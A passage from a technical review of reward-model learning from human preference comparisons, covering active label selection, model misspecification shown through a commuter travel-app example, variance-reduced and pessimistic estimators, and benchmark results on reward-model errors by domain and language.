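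Confidence intervals are also harder to use when a method chooses comparisons based on earlier labels. The interval that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of comparisons does not depend on the labels. Their algorithm with the full guarantee therefore ends by collecting new labels for every comparison it chose in the main rounds, and fits the final weights only to these new labels.

For neural networks, *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces feature differences with differences in the reward's gradient. It computes the error bound at the learned parameters rather than the unknown true ones, so a developer can use the bound to plan further data collection. But the theorem requires those gradients to vary in every direction, which takes at least as many comparisons as trainable parameters. That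 is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule modelled on Muldrew's in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses for comparison. The researchers trained several small open models with the same number of labels under each selection method. An automated judge supplied the labels and later compared the trained model's answers with the initial model's. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons the trained model won when the goal was harmlessness, first for random and then for active selection. Each figure is an average of three runs.

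| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 73.7, 96.5 | 97.9, 96.7 | 78.9, 97.4 |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 86.3, 87.5 | 60.2, 60.5 | 54.9, 75.9 |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 77.1, 72.7 | 60.9, 61.5 | 73.6, 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5, 78.5 | 85.1, 66.4 | 68.5, 65.1 |

Active and random selection each won six of the twelve comparisons. Active selection's largest gains came with DeBERTa and Beaver, where a high win rate can be misleading. In one run with Gemma and Beaver, the model's answers grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection won for all three models.

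Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. With Beaver as judge, random selection lowered Gemma's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points because some collapsed and others did not. Oh and colleagues say that the difference was much smaller for the other models, but it was similar in their results for Llama with DeBERTa, where accuracy fell by 11.5 points with random selection and 0.9 with active selection.

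The researchers suggest that random selection does well because responses from the current model are already varied and relevant. They also object to the computing time, since a round of active selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. This objection is strong when labels come from a cheap automated judge, but a few minutes of computing may cost little compared with a batch of labels from doctors or lawyers. The study tested only one selection rule, which was not APO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

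*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which two responses to label, using the prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from 30 open models. For most of the rules, a language model judged the chosen pair. An ensemble of small networks estimated each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. The table gives the improvement over the initial model, in percentage points, for a reward model trained on the labels and for a language model trained on them with DPO.

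| Rule | Responses it pairs | Reward model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that are each plausibly the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One plausibly best and one plausibly worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
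| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to APO. For reward models, it beats random selection by slightly less than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, and for DPO it does worse than random selection. The next two rules come from bandit problems, where the goal includes showing good responses during learning. These rules often pair two strong responses, and in this test they produced worse models than random selection did.

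Melikidze and colleagues introduced the last two rules, which aim to choose responses that differ greatly in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, these rules led to better DPO models than random selection did with 60,000. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The rules choose only the responses, so the study does not test which prompts to label.

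These findings seem to conflict. Das and colleagues warn against one-sided comparisons, Zhao and Jun favour close calls, and Melikidze and colleagues get the best results from large differences. The Bradley-Terry model can partly reconcile them. Suppose two responses differ by $k$ on a single feature with weight $\theta$, so that their reward difference is $u=\theta k$. The information that one label gives about the weight is

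$$k^2\,\sigma'(\theta k)=\frac{u^2\sigma'(u)}{\theta^2},$$

which is greatest at $u\approx2.4$, where 92% of people agree. A difference of 0.1 gives less than 1% as much information, and a difference of 9.2 gives about 2%. Two nearly identical responses teach little. A close call can still teach a lot if the responses differ greatly on several features whose effects cancel out. A clear difference also makes the judge's label more reliable, which is part of the explanation that Melikidze and colleagues give.

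Active selection has also helped with a different kind of label, used to train models that score individual steps of a solution. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), training on 256,000 actively selected examples gave better results than training on a random sample of the same size from a pool of over a million. This makes it hard to conclude that random selection is generally as good. *ActiveDPO* suggests that it might be when the labels are very noisy, because active methods should then perform similarly.

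### Selection when the model is misspecified

The guarantees for APO, and those of Zhao and Jun and of Chen and colleagues, assume that the model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if it isn't, the limit of the fit depends on how often people label each comparison. The rule for selecting comparisons therefore affects what the model converges to as well as how fast it learns.

Choosing which contexts to label can help. In the example of the two bus routes, the best design was to label only contexts where the walk differs by ten minutes. APO chooses exactly those contexts because their feature difference is larger, so the app recommends the right route when people use it.

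The same tendency to choose large feature differences can do harm. In the travel app without a rain feature, suppose traffic makes the bus slower in bad weather, so the bicycle saves 11 minutes on a rainy day and 10 on a dry one. Even with the extra minute saved, the bus is better by 0.9 on rainy days, while the bicycle is better by 1 on dry days. With only one feature, the comparison with the largest feature difference is always the most uncertain, so APO labels only rainy days. The weight converges to −0.9/1.1, or about −0.82, and the app recommends the bus every day. If 90% of days are dry, the average gap is 0.9. With random labels, the app would recommend the bicycle every day and the average gap would be 0.09.

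If the bicycle saved 9 minutes on rainy days instead of 11, APO would label only dry days, and the app would always recommend cycling instead of never recommending it. The uncertainty formula does not include how often people meet a context or how badly the model fits there. The worst-case guarantee for the best design, $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt d)$, still holds, but with a misfit this large it only limits the gap to 1.9.

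Zhao and Jun's rule would not expose the error either. Once the fitted weight is clearly positive or negative, the confidence intervals for both kinds of day exclude zero, so the rule treats both as settled even though the app is wrong about one of them.

A wrong choice model can cause the same problem even when no feature is missing. In the careless-clicks example, the app gave the wrong advice on the short rainy route unless people labelled that route too.

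| Context | Feature difference | True reward difference | Fitted, equal random labels | Fitted, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, short route | (−1, 0) | +1 | +0.38 | +0.78 |
| Rainy, long route | (−1, 4.5) | −8 | −2.53 | −2.19 |
| Rainy, short route | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.27 | +0.12 |

APO never labels the short rainy route. Its feature difference is a weighted average of the other two (7/9 of the first and 2/9 of the second), so its uncertainty is always below the larger of theirs. The gap of 1 on that route therefore persists, whereas random selection would avoid it.

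The experiments by Das et al., Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. do not isolate this effect, because none compares a selection rule under a correct model with the same rule under a deliberately wrong one. The closest evidence comes from another rule tested by Melikidze et al., which always pairs responses from a small and a large Qwen model. It produced the best DPO models of all nine rules, with an average gain of 13.7 points, but its reward model gained only 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random selection. The choice of comparisons can therefore greatly change what a model learns, but the poor reward model might also be due to missing coverage or to wrong labels, since the large model's response is always labeled as better without being checked.

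In a direct test, researchers would write the reward themselves, hide one of its features from the model, and compare labels from selected contexts with labels from random ones as the number of labels grows. If selection affected only the speed of learning, the gaps under the two methods would approach the same value. In the travel app, they would instead approach 0.9 and 0.09.

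## Richer models, corrected estimators and cautious policies

A developer who learns that the travel app gives bad advice in the rain can add features to its reward model, use a better estimator with the existing features, or act more cautiously on the model's scores. Only adding features can make the advice right in both wet and dry weather, and this works only if some of the labels come from rainy days.

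### Repairing the two-context example

In the two-context example, the bicycle is better by 1 in context A (dry days) and worse by 1 in context B (rainy days). The app's only feature is the time saved, which is 1 in both. Suppose the makers add a second feature, the extra time a cyclist spends in the rain, again in units of ten minutes. It is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the feature differences are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights must satisfy

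$$\theta_1=1,\qquad \theta_1+\theta_2=-1,$$

which gives $\theta=(1,-2)$. These are the commuters' true weights.

| Features | Labels | Limiting weights | Fitted difference in A | Fitted difference in B | Wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 90% from A | 0.78 | +0.78 | +0.78 | B |
| Time saved | Half from A, half from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | A or B, depending on the sample |
| Time saved and rain | All from A | 1 and undetermined | +1 | +1 if the fit sets the rain weight to zero | B |
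| Time saved and rain | Some from each | 1 and −2 | +1 | −1 | Neither |

In the third row, the model is adequate, but the app can't learn from the labels how much commuters mind the rain. In the last row, the mix of labels no longer affects the limit, only how fast the fit approaches it in each context.

A drawback of the repair is that, with two weights for two contexts, the fitted difference in B depends only on the labels from B, however many people answer on dry days. If ten people answer on rainy days, and each prefers the bus with probability 73%, a majority will favour the bicycle about 3% of the time. Another 7% of the time the ten will split evenly, and the app will score the two options equally. With 20 rainy-day labels, the chance of a majority for the bicycle falls to 0.7% and the chance of a tie to 1.6%.

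That is a small drawback here, because the one-feature app is almost always wrong in B. But if the weather made no difference and the bicycle were better by 1 every day, then with 90 labels from A and ten from B, the one-feature app would almost never err, while the two-feature app would give the wrong advice in B about 3% of the time. Adding a feature replaces a lasting error with a temporary one, so when there is no lasting error, it only adds a temporary one.

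Developers often compromise by adding a penalty, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta_2^2$, that keeps the new weight near zero until there is enough evidence from the labels to move it. Suppose many dry-day labels have fixed the weight on time at 1, and seven of the ten rainy-day commuters choose the bus. Without a penalty, the fitted difference in B is −0.85. With $\lambda=1$ it is −0.29, which still favours the bus, but with $\lambda=5$ it is +0.40 and the app recommends the bicycle. If 100 people answered on rainy days in the same proportions, the fit with $\lambda=5$ would give −0.51 and the app would recommend the bus. The model can therefore still correct the error under a fixed penalty, but it needs more labels to do so.

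### Context-specific weights and nonlinear heads

The rain feature is a simple case of context-specific weights. More generally, a developer can sort contexts into groups and give each group $g$ its own correction to the shared weights:

$$r(x,a)=(\theta+\delta_{g(x)})\cdot\phi(x,a).$$

With 768 features and 100 kinds of prompt, there are 76,800 corrections, so most of them need a penalty. The developer also has to know which groups matter.

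A nonlinear head can find such interactions itself. Suppose the features include the time saved by an action, $s$ (1 for the bicycle and 0 for the bus), and a flag $f$ that is 1 on rainy days. In a linear model the flag cancels out. A head that can apply a simple nonlinear function first can instead use the score

$$s-2\max(0,\,s+f-1).$$

On a dry day this gives 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the bus. On a rainy day it gives −1 and 0, so one nonlinear unit is enough to make the flag useful. The head still needs rainy-day labels to learn the −2, and it can't help if the weather isn't in its input.

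*BaseReward* (2025) compares heads for reward models that score answers about images. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right on two benchmarks. Tanh and SiLU are common nonlinear functions applied between layers.

| Head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Two layers, nothing between them | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Two layers with Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
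| Two layers with SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Three layers with SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Four layers with SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| Five layers with SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The best nonlinear head beats the linear one by more than 5 points on both benchmarks, but the greater range of functions it can express probably explains only part of the gain. Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them can express only what a single layer can, yet they still gained 2.9 points on the second benchmark. A three-layer head can closely approximate anything a two-layer head can express, yet it scored 5.1 points lower than the two-layer head on the first. Some of the differences must therefore come from how training went.

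In *IntelliAsk* (2026), the reward model for research questions has a still larger head, a small Transformer that takes as input a frozen language model's hidden states for the last 50 tokens. This head worked better than an ordinary nonlinear one.

### Changing the features themselves

A head can only use information that the frozen features retain. The clearest evidence comes from a related problem, choosing which search system should handle a question. *RAGCompass* (2026) reports that about twenty designs for a head on a frozen network all scored between 0.344 and 0.353, whatever their depth or loss function. Training the head and the network together raised the score to between 0.360 and 0.362. A new head fitted to that retrained network, after it was frozen, scored 0.360, so the small improvement came from the features.

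Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a much larger effect with reward models for images and text. They fitted a linear head to a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, using 15,000 comparisons from a public preference dataset. Training the whole network on the same comparisons raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. Using an intermediate layer of the 4-billion-parameter model instead of the last layer also raised accuracy, by 5.8 points, without new labels or training the network.

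Whether the frozen features are good enough depends on the comparisons. Li and colleagues also made comparisons without human labels, by changing one fact in an image's caption, such as a red fence to a blue one, and treating the original as the better response. With these comparisons, a head on the frozen network did as well as a fully trained network. Using four times as many comparisons, training for twice as long or using a different loss changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

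Sun proposes another change of loss, replacing the Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary binary classifier. This may make fitting easier, but the classifier uses the same embeddings, so it adds no information about the context.

### Scoring pairs instead of single responses

Every model so far gives each response one number. If preferences run in a circle, no such numbers can reproduce people's choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which gives each response several numbers and computes a score for the pair. In a simple version, each response has two numbers, $(u,v)$, and the log-odds that people prefer $a$ to $b$ are

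$$u_av_b-v_au_b.$$

If $v$ is 1 for every response, this is $u_a-u_b$ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the three responses A, B and C are arrows of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the model predicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the votes.

Such a model would also correct the attention example, in which the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranked B first. The pairs (1, 0) for A, (5, 0.4) for B and (0, 0.4) for C reproduce the three log-odds exactly (0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C), so A beats both B and C. This correction requires labels comparing A with B, however, and the model still represents only what people chose. It would rank college chatbot answers that leave out the Pell Grant above those that mention it, because 80% of users prefer them.

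When preferences form a cycle, a model that scores pairs of responses has no best response for a greedy policy to choose. Developers then need another rule, such as a random mixture of responses that no single response beats on average.

On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers, the General Preference Model judged 82.3% of pairs correctly with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same 80,000 comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%. These results don't show that circular preferences caused the difference, because the benchmark tests one pair at a time and a model that assigns one number per response could in principle get every answer right.

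Other models read both responses together and write out their reasoning before naming the better one. *BaseReward* compares this approach, under a common training protocol, with a linear head that scores one response at a time. The reasoning model was right 82.2% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, against 64.5% for the linear head, but it did worse on VL-RewardBench, at 71.4% against 75.6%. Its largest advantage was on questions about safety and bias, at 99.6% against 42.9%. However, changing only the training data produced a gain of similar size for the linear head, so this advantage is weaker evidence for the richer model than its size suggests.

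### Variance-reduced preference optimization

A developer who has to keep a small model can still change the estimator. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which trains a simple primary model with the help of a richer auxiliary model that predicts people's choices. The auxiliary model may score pairs of responses, as the General Preference Model does.

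Let $c_i$ be the $i$-th comparison, $y_i$ its label, $\ell_\theta(c,y)$ the log-loss of the primary model and $q(y\mid c)$ the auxiliary model's probability for label $y$. VRPO minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(c_i,y_i)-\sum_y q(y\mid c_i)\,\ell_\theta(c_i,y)+\mathbb{E}_{c'}\sum_y q(y\mid c')\,\ell_\theta(c',y)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second subtracts the expected loss on the same comparison under the auxiliary model. The third adds the expected loss, under the same model, on comparisons $c'$ that keep the prompt but pair new responses from the reference policy. If the labelled responses also came from that policy, the last two terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. They don't cancel exactly in any one sample, and if the auxiliary model is good, the difference corrects for chance variation in which responses people compared.

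Because the extra terms cancel on average, VRPO has the same limit as ordinary fitting, the weights $\bar\theta$ that minimize the expected loss. Ye and colleagues prove that the average loss of true reward is approximately

$$R(\bar\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,M\big),$$

where $R(\bar\theta)$ is the loss at the limit and $M$ measures how sharply performance falls as the weights move away from it. VRPO reduces the variance in the second term, which fades as labels accumulate anyway. The first term, the persistent gap, is the same for both methods. VRPO therefore reduces the variance around a biased limit and leaves the bias in place.

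In the earlier three-response DPO example, with all pairs equally common, the policy's one parameter converges to −0.43, while the best value is about −1.00. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the ordinary estimate is about 0.047. VRPO with a perfect auxiliary model reduces it to 0.043, which is 15% less variance, but the estimate still converges to a value 0.57 away from the best one.

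In the travel app with one feature, VRPO would change nothing, and the weight would still converge to 0.78. Commuters compare the same two actions every day, so there is no variation in the responses to correct for, and the method keeps the surveyed mix of contexts. VRPO also gives no improvement in large samples when the primary model is correct, but it is then doubly robust, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth if either the auxiliary model or the assumed reference policy is right.

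The theorem about lost reward assumes that $\bar\theta$, the best predictor of people's choices, also gives the highest true reward of any weights in the class. This assumption excludes the most worrying cases and is false in the three-response example. Ye and colleagues call it restrictive in their appendix and give a version of the theorem without it, but that version only shows that VRPO lowers the upper bound on the loss. The loss itself could rise, because if an estimator converges to weights that favor the wrong action, reducing its variance makes it favor that action more consistently.

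### What the VRPO experiments measured

In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for film reviews, and the researchers simulated the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. VRPO reached an average reward of about 0.95 out of 1 when the auxiliary model and the reference policy were both correct. The average was between 0.8 and 0.95 when one of them was wrong, and below 0.8 when both were wrong. The wrong auxiliary model reversed every choice probability.

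They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with those of other methods. Each range covers five settings for how randomly the models chose words.

| VRPO against | Comparisons VRPO won |
|---|---|
| DPO | 78–81% |
| DPO with the same hinge loss as VRPO | 81–84% |
| Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels | 53–64% |

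Applying the same correction to a separate reward model and then training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced a version that won between 48% and 64% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

VRPO beat DPO by large margins, but the experiments can't show that it removed a persistent gap, because they hold the number of labels fixed. In theory, its advantage should shrink as labels accumulate. The auxiliary model adds predicted labels for newly generated responses, which could help in ways the theorem doesn't describe. The judge can also be wrong, as in one published example where it praised the accuracy of a VRPO answer that said people can flap their arms about 12 times a second. Longer answers don't seem to explain the whole result, however. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate against the model from before preference training was 93% for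 VRPO and 84% for DPO.

### Acting on a lower confidence bound

A cautious policy leaves the estimate as it is and changes how the system acts on it. Zhu and colleagues call their method pessimistic maximum likelihood. It first builds a confidence set, which contains all the weights that fit the labels about as well as the estimate $\hat\theta$:

$$\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f\big\},$$

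where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the labelled comparisons and $f$ is a margin of error that shrinks as labels accumulate. It then values each policy by the worst weights in the set. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the actions that policy $\pi$ takes, and $v$ the features of some reference choice. The pessimistic value is

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

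A cautious method scores each policy by a lower confidence bound, which is the policy's estimated value minus a penalty that is large when the labels provide little information about the actions the policy takes. It then chooses the policy with the highest bound.

Suppose the makers of the two-feature app have no rainy-day labels. They assume that the weight on rain lies between −2 and 2, and they use the bus as the reference choice. In the worst case, cycling in the rain is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 relative to the bus, so the app recommends the bus on rainy days and the bicycle on dry days. Both recommendations are correct. A greedy policy with a rain weight of zero would recommend the bicycle every day.

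The result depended partly on the choice of reference. If the app's makers had chosen the bicycle as the reference, switching to the bus in the rain would be worth −1 by the estimate and −3 in the worst case, so the app would keep recommending the bicycle. In an unlabelled context, a pessimistic policy falls back on the default, so its advice is only as good as that default. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

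Their guarantee reflects this dependence. With high probability, the average gap is at most of order

$$f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The labels need to cover only the difference between the best policy and the reference, and it doesn't matter if they leave other actions uncovered. In the four-action example where the greedy policy's average gap never falls below 0.1, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

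Zhu and colleagues say this algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They see the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Why a confidence set can exclude the truth

The guarantee requires the true weights to lie in the confidence set, and the proof that they do assumes a reward that is linear in the recorded features. Without the rain feature, the set surrounds the wrong value. With 100,000 labels, 90% of them from dry days, even the lowest weight in the 95% interval is about 0.76 and favours the bicycle, so the cautious app recommends cycling in the rain, just as the greedy one does. With fewer labels, the interval would be wider and the cautious app might stay with the bus, but this protection is accidental and more labels remove it.

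The penalty for departing from the reference model has a similar limit. If the reference model recommends each option half the time and the penalty $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy recommends the bicycle on 69% of rainy days. Raising $\beta$ to 10 reduces this to 52%. The right reward would give 27% with $\beta=1$, but with the wrong reward, no positive $\beta$ brings the share below 50%.

A developer could widen the confidence set to allow for the misfit. In this example the misspecification level is 1, because the best single weight, zero, is off by 1 in both contexts. The estimated difference could then be wrong by about 2, so the app could never establish that the bicycle's advantage of 0.78 is real. The wider set contains the truth, but the app would recommend the bus every day, even on dry days, when it had been rightly recommending the bicycle. If 90% of days are dry, the average gap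 would rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The developer would also need to know the size of the misfit. Foster and colleagues point out that estimating it doesn't seem possible without knowing the true reward. Steier says existing guarantees for learning from fixed data assume a correct model.

### Finding out which error is at work

A small experiment can help a developer choose the right repair. The developer collects new labels in the context where the system seems to fail, sets some aside for testing, and refits the model with and without extra features.

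Suppose the travel app's original survey had 900 labels from dry days and 100 from rainy ones. The makers collect 400 more on rainy days, use 300 for fitting and keep 100 for the test. Without the rain feature, the refitted one-feature model predicts that 59% of commuters will choose the bicycle in any weather. About 27 of the 100 test commuters do, which is more than six standard errors below the prediction. The prediction for dry days also gets worse, because the true share there is 73%. With the rain feature added, the model predicts about 27% for rainy days and 73% for dry ones, and the average log-loss on the rainy-day test falls from 0.79 to 0.58.

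If the app already had the rain feature and the only problem was that its first survey left out rainy days, the new labels would correct its advice in the rain without making its predictions for dry days worse. Adding more features would then make little difference.

| Fault | Old features, new rainy-day labels | Extra feature, old labels | Extra feature, new rainy-day labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few rainy-day labels, or none | Right in both contexts | No improvement | Right in both contexts |
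| Missing feature | Wrong in at least one context | Right if the old labels include enough rainy days | Right in both contexts |
| People judge by something other than the reward | Still wrong in the rain | Still wrong in the rain | Still wrong in the rain |

The makers should test on fresh labels, because extra features nearly always improve the fit to the labels used for fitting. They also need fresh labels if they found the failing context by searching, because among a hundred kinds of prompt with ten labels each, a few will seem to fail by chance. Small differences take more labels to detect than large ones. If the model predicted 55% and the true share were 45%, the difference would be only about two standard errors with 100 test labels.

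For a neural network, the comparison is between refitting a head on frozen features and training more of the network, with the same labels and several runs of each. As a related check for reinforcement learning, Steier recommends fitting a linear model, measuring its errors on held-out data, and treating errors that grow with task length as a sign that the features are inadequate.

Published comparisons already cover parts of this test. In *BaseReward*, the evidence points to missing coverage in the training data, rather than a limit of the simple model, as the reason for the linear head's weakness on safety and bias. When the researchers changed only the training data, the accuracy of single-response models on those questions ranged from 38.2% to 97.7%. Each run replaced the whole dataset, so the diagnosis is incomplete. Training on Tulu-3, a text-only dataset, gave 94.7% accuracy on safety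 but 60.4% on hallucination questions, compared with 78.4% on hallucination for the dataset that gave the poor safety result. A run on both datasets together would show whether one model can do well on both kinds of question.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They retrained their linear head on the language model's own captions, using automatic checks to label errors. When the new head chose among candidate captions, the share mentioning objects not in the image fell by 5.1 points compared with the original caption writer, but the head scored lower on every reward benchmark. Either the linear head couldn't express both kinds of preference, or the new comparisons no longer covered the old cases. Refitting on both sets of comparisons, first with the network frozen and then unfrozen, would distinguish these explanations.

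The test can mislead developers when the choice model is wrong. In the careless-clicks example, labels from the short rainy route correct the advice there, but the fitted model still doesn't reproduce the observed shares. Adding a feature for that route would make the model match them and leave the recommendations right, but a developer would wrongly conclude that the reward had lacked a feature.

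The hurried commuters, who think only of journey time when they answer the survey, are a more serious case. Every refitted model would correctly predict their held-out answers and still recommend the bicycle in the rain. The makers would have to ask a different question to find that error, for example by surveying the same commuters after they arrive.

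## What measurements on language-model reward models show

If the theory carries over to large networks, a reward model should be accurate on average but keep making the same mistakes in particular kinds of context. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 show that errors do concentrate in particular kinds of context. There is much less evidence on whether they last, because few researchers have tracked the errors in each kind of context while adding labels.

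### Accuracy by kind of prompt

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the model is right if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "focus" prompts test whether the model detects off-topic responses, and the "precise instructions" prompts include constraints such as answering without the letter u. The table shows the percentage right for some of the models.

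| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 37.2 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 45.0 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 |

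The average includes the sixth domain, questions with several right answers. All 21 models in the main results did worst on the precise instructions domain, which has 160 prompts. The sampling error is therefore about four percentage points, far too small to explain gaps of 30 to 50 points. The 21 results are not independent, though, because many of the models share a base network or training data.

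The accuracy score for a single domain can also obscure opposite errors. *RM-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, has 441 safety prompts. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 284 are harmful requests that a model should refuse. The other 157 only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and should be answered. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 64% on the safety prompts while getting every harmless one wrong.

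A low score on one kind of prompt may come from missing labels, missing features, unreliable labels, or wrong answers in the benchmark. Few studies vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

The benchmark's answers for precise instructions are unlikely to be wrong, because Malik and colleagues checked them with a program and then by hand. The network can't fully explain the low scores either, because Skywork's two models start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama network and the later one scores 24 points higher.

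Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, varying the base network and the source of the labels. A set of comparisons from Skywork helped most with focus and safety, while a set from the Tulu project helped more with factuality. For every base network, training on both sets gave a better average score than training on either alone. We would expect this if many of the errors came from gaps in what the training data covered.

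In mathematics, by contrast, neither source of labels had a clear advantage, but models based on Qwen 2.5 7B beat even those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama networks. What the network could already do mattered more than which of the two sets of labels it received. However, Malik and colleagues compared the best of several training runs for each combination, so some of the smaller differences may come from tuning.

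### Error curves as labels accumulate

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring whether errors last in *WorldPM*. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained networks of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair only once, and tracked the log-loss on 12 test sets during training. This setup is close to the conditions in the definition of a persistent gap, because the number of comparisons grows while their source stays fixed.

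Three of the tests contain deliberately flawed responses, such as well-written answers that are off topic or contain a factual error. On these tests, the loss kept falling as the number of labels grew, for networks of every size, even though the labels came from ordinary forum votes.

Six tests, in subjects such as programming, mathematics and science, have answers that can be checked. Large networks improved steadily on more of these tests than small ones, which improved little or not at all. The labels and tests were the same for every network, so they cannot explain why only the small networks stopped improving. The result is consistent with an error that only a different model can remove. However, Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and these settings may have suited the large networks better.

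The remaining tests record subjective preferences, and the loss on them showed no clear trend at any model size. Wang and colleagues found that their models became less sensitive to style as training continued, whereas some of these tests favour longer or richer responses. If that is the reason, the forum voters and the tests' judges wanted different things. More forum votes would then not remove the disagreement, and it isn't clear that the reward model is wrong.

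These curves are limited evidence about recommendations. Log-loss can stay level while accuracy improves if the model also becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. A flat curve may also turn down later. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter network dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, and nobody could have predicted this from the smooth curve before it.

Another experiment shows that a reward model doesn't always need labels from the contexts where people use it. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter network on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums, and also on StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

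| Source of labels | Human votes in Chatbot Arena | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |

The model trained only on mathematics answers did about as well on general tests as the one trained on every board, and much better than the one trained on Reddit. In the linear theory, a model generalizes this way when the feature differences in its training contexts span those in the test contexts. A prompt's topic is therefore an unreliable guide to coverage. The Reddit model's low scores may reflect what Reddit users vote for more than the subjects they discuss.

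### Languages outside the training data

*mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still generally do worse outside English. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), an implicit reward learned from English preferences identified the preferred response 71% of the time in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. This suggests that what is learned from English preferences carries over in part to other languages. A shortage of text can't fully explain the order, since Spanish came last even though Spanish text is plentiful.

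Some of a reward model's errors can be corrected without changing its weights. *Relic* (2025) found that open reward models were often unreliable in Indian languages with little available text. Adding a few well-chosen examples to the prompt, some from related languages with more text, made the scores more reliable. Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have contained some of the information needed to score responses in these languages.

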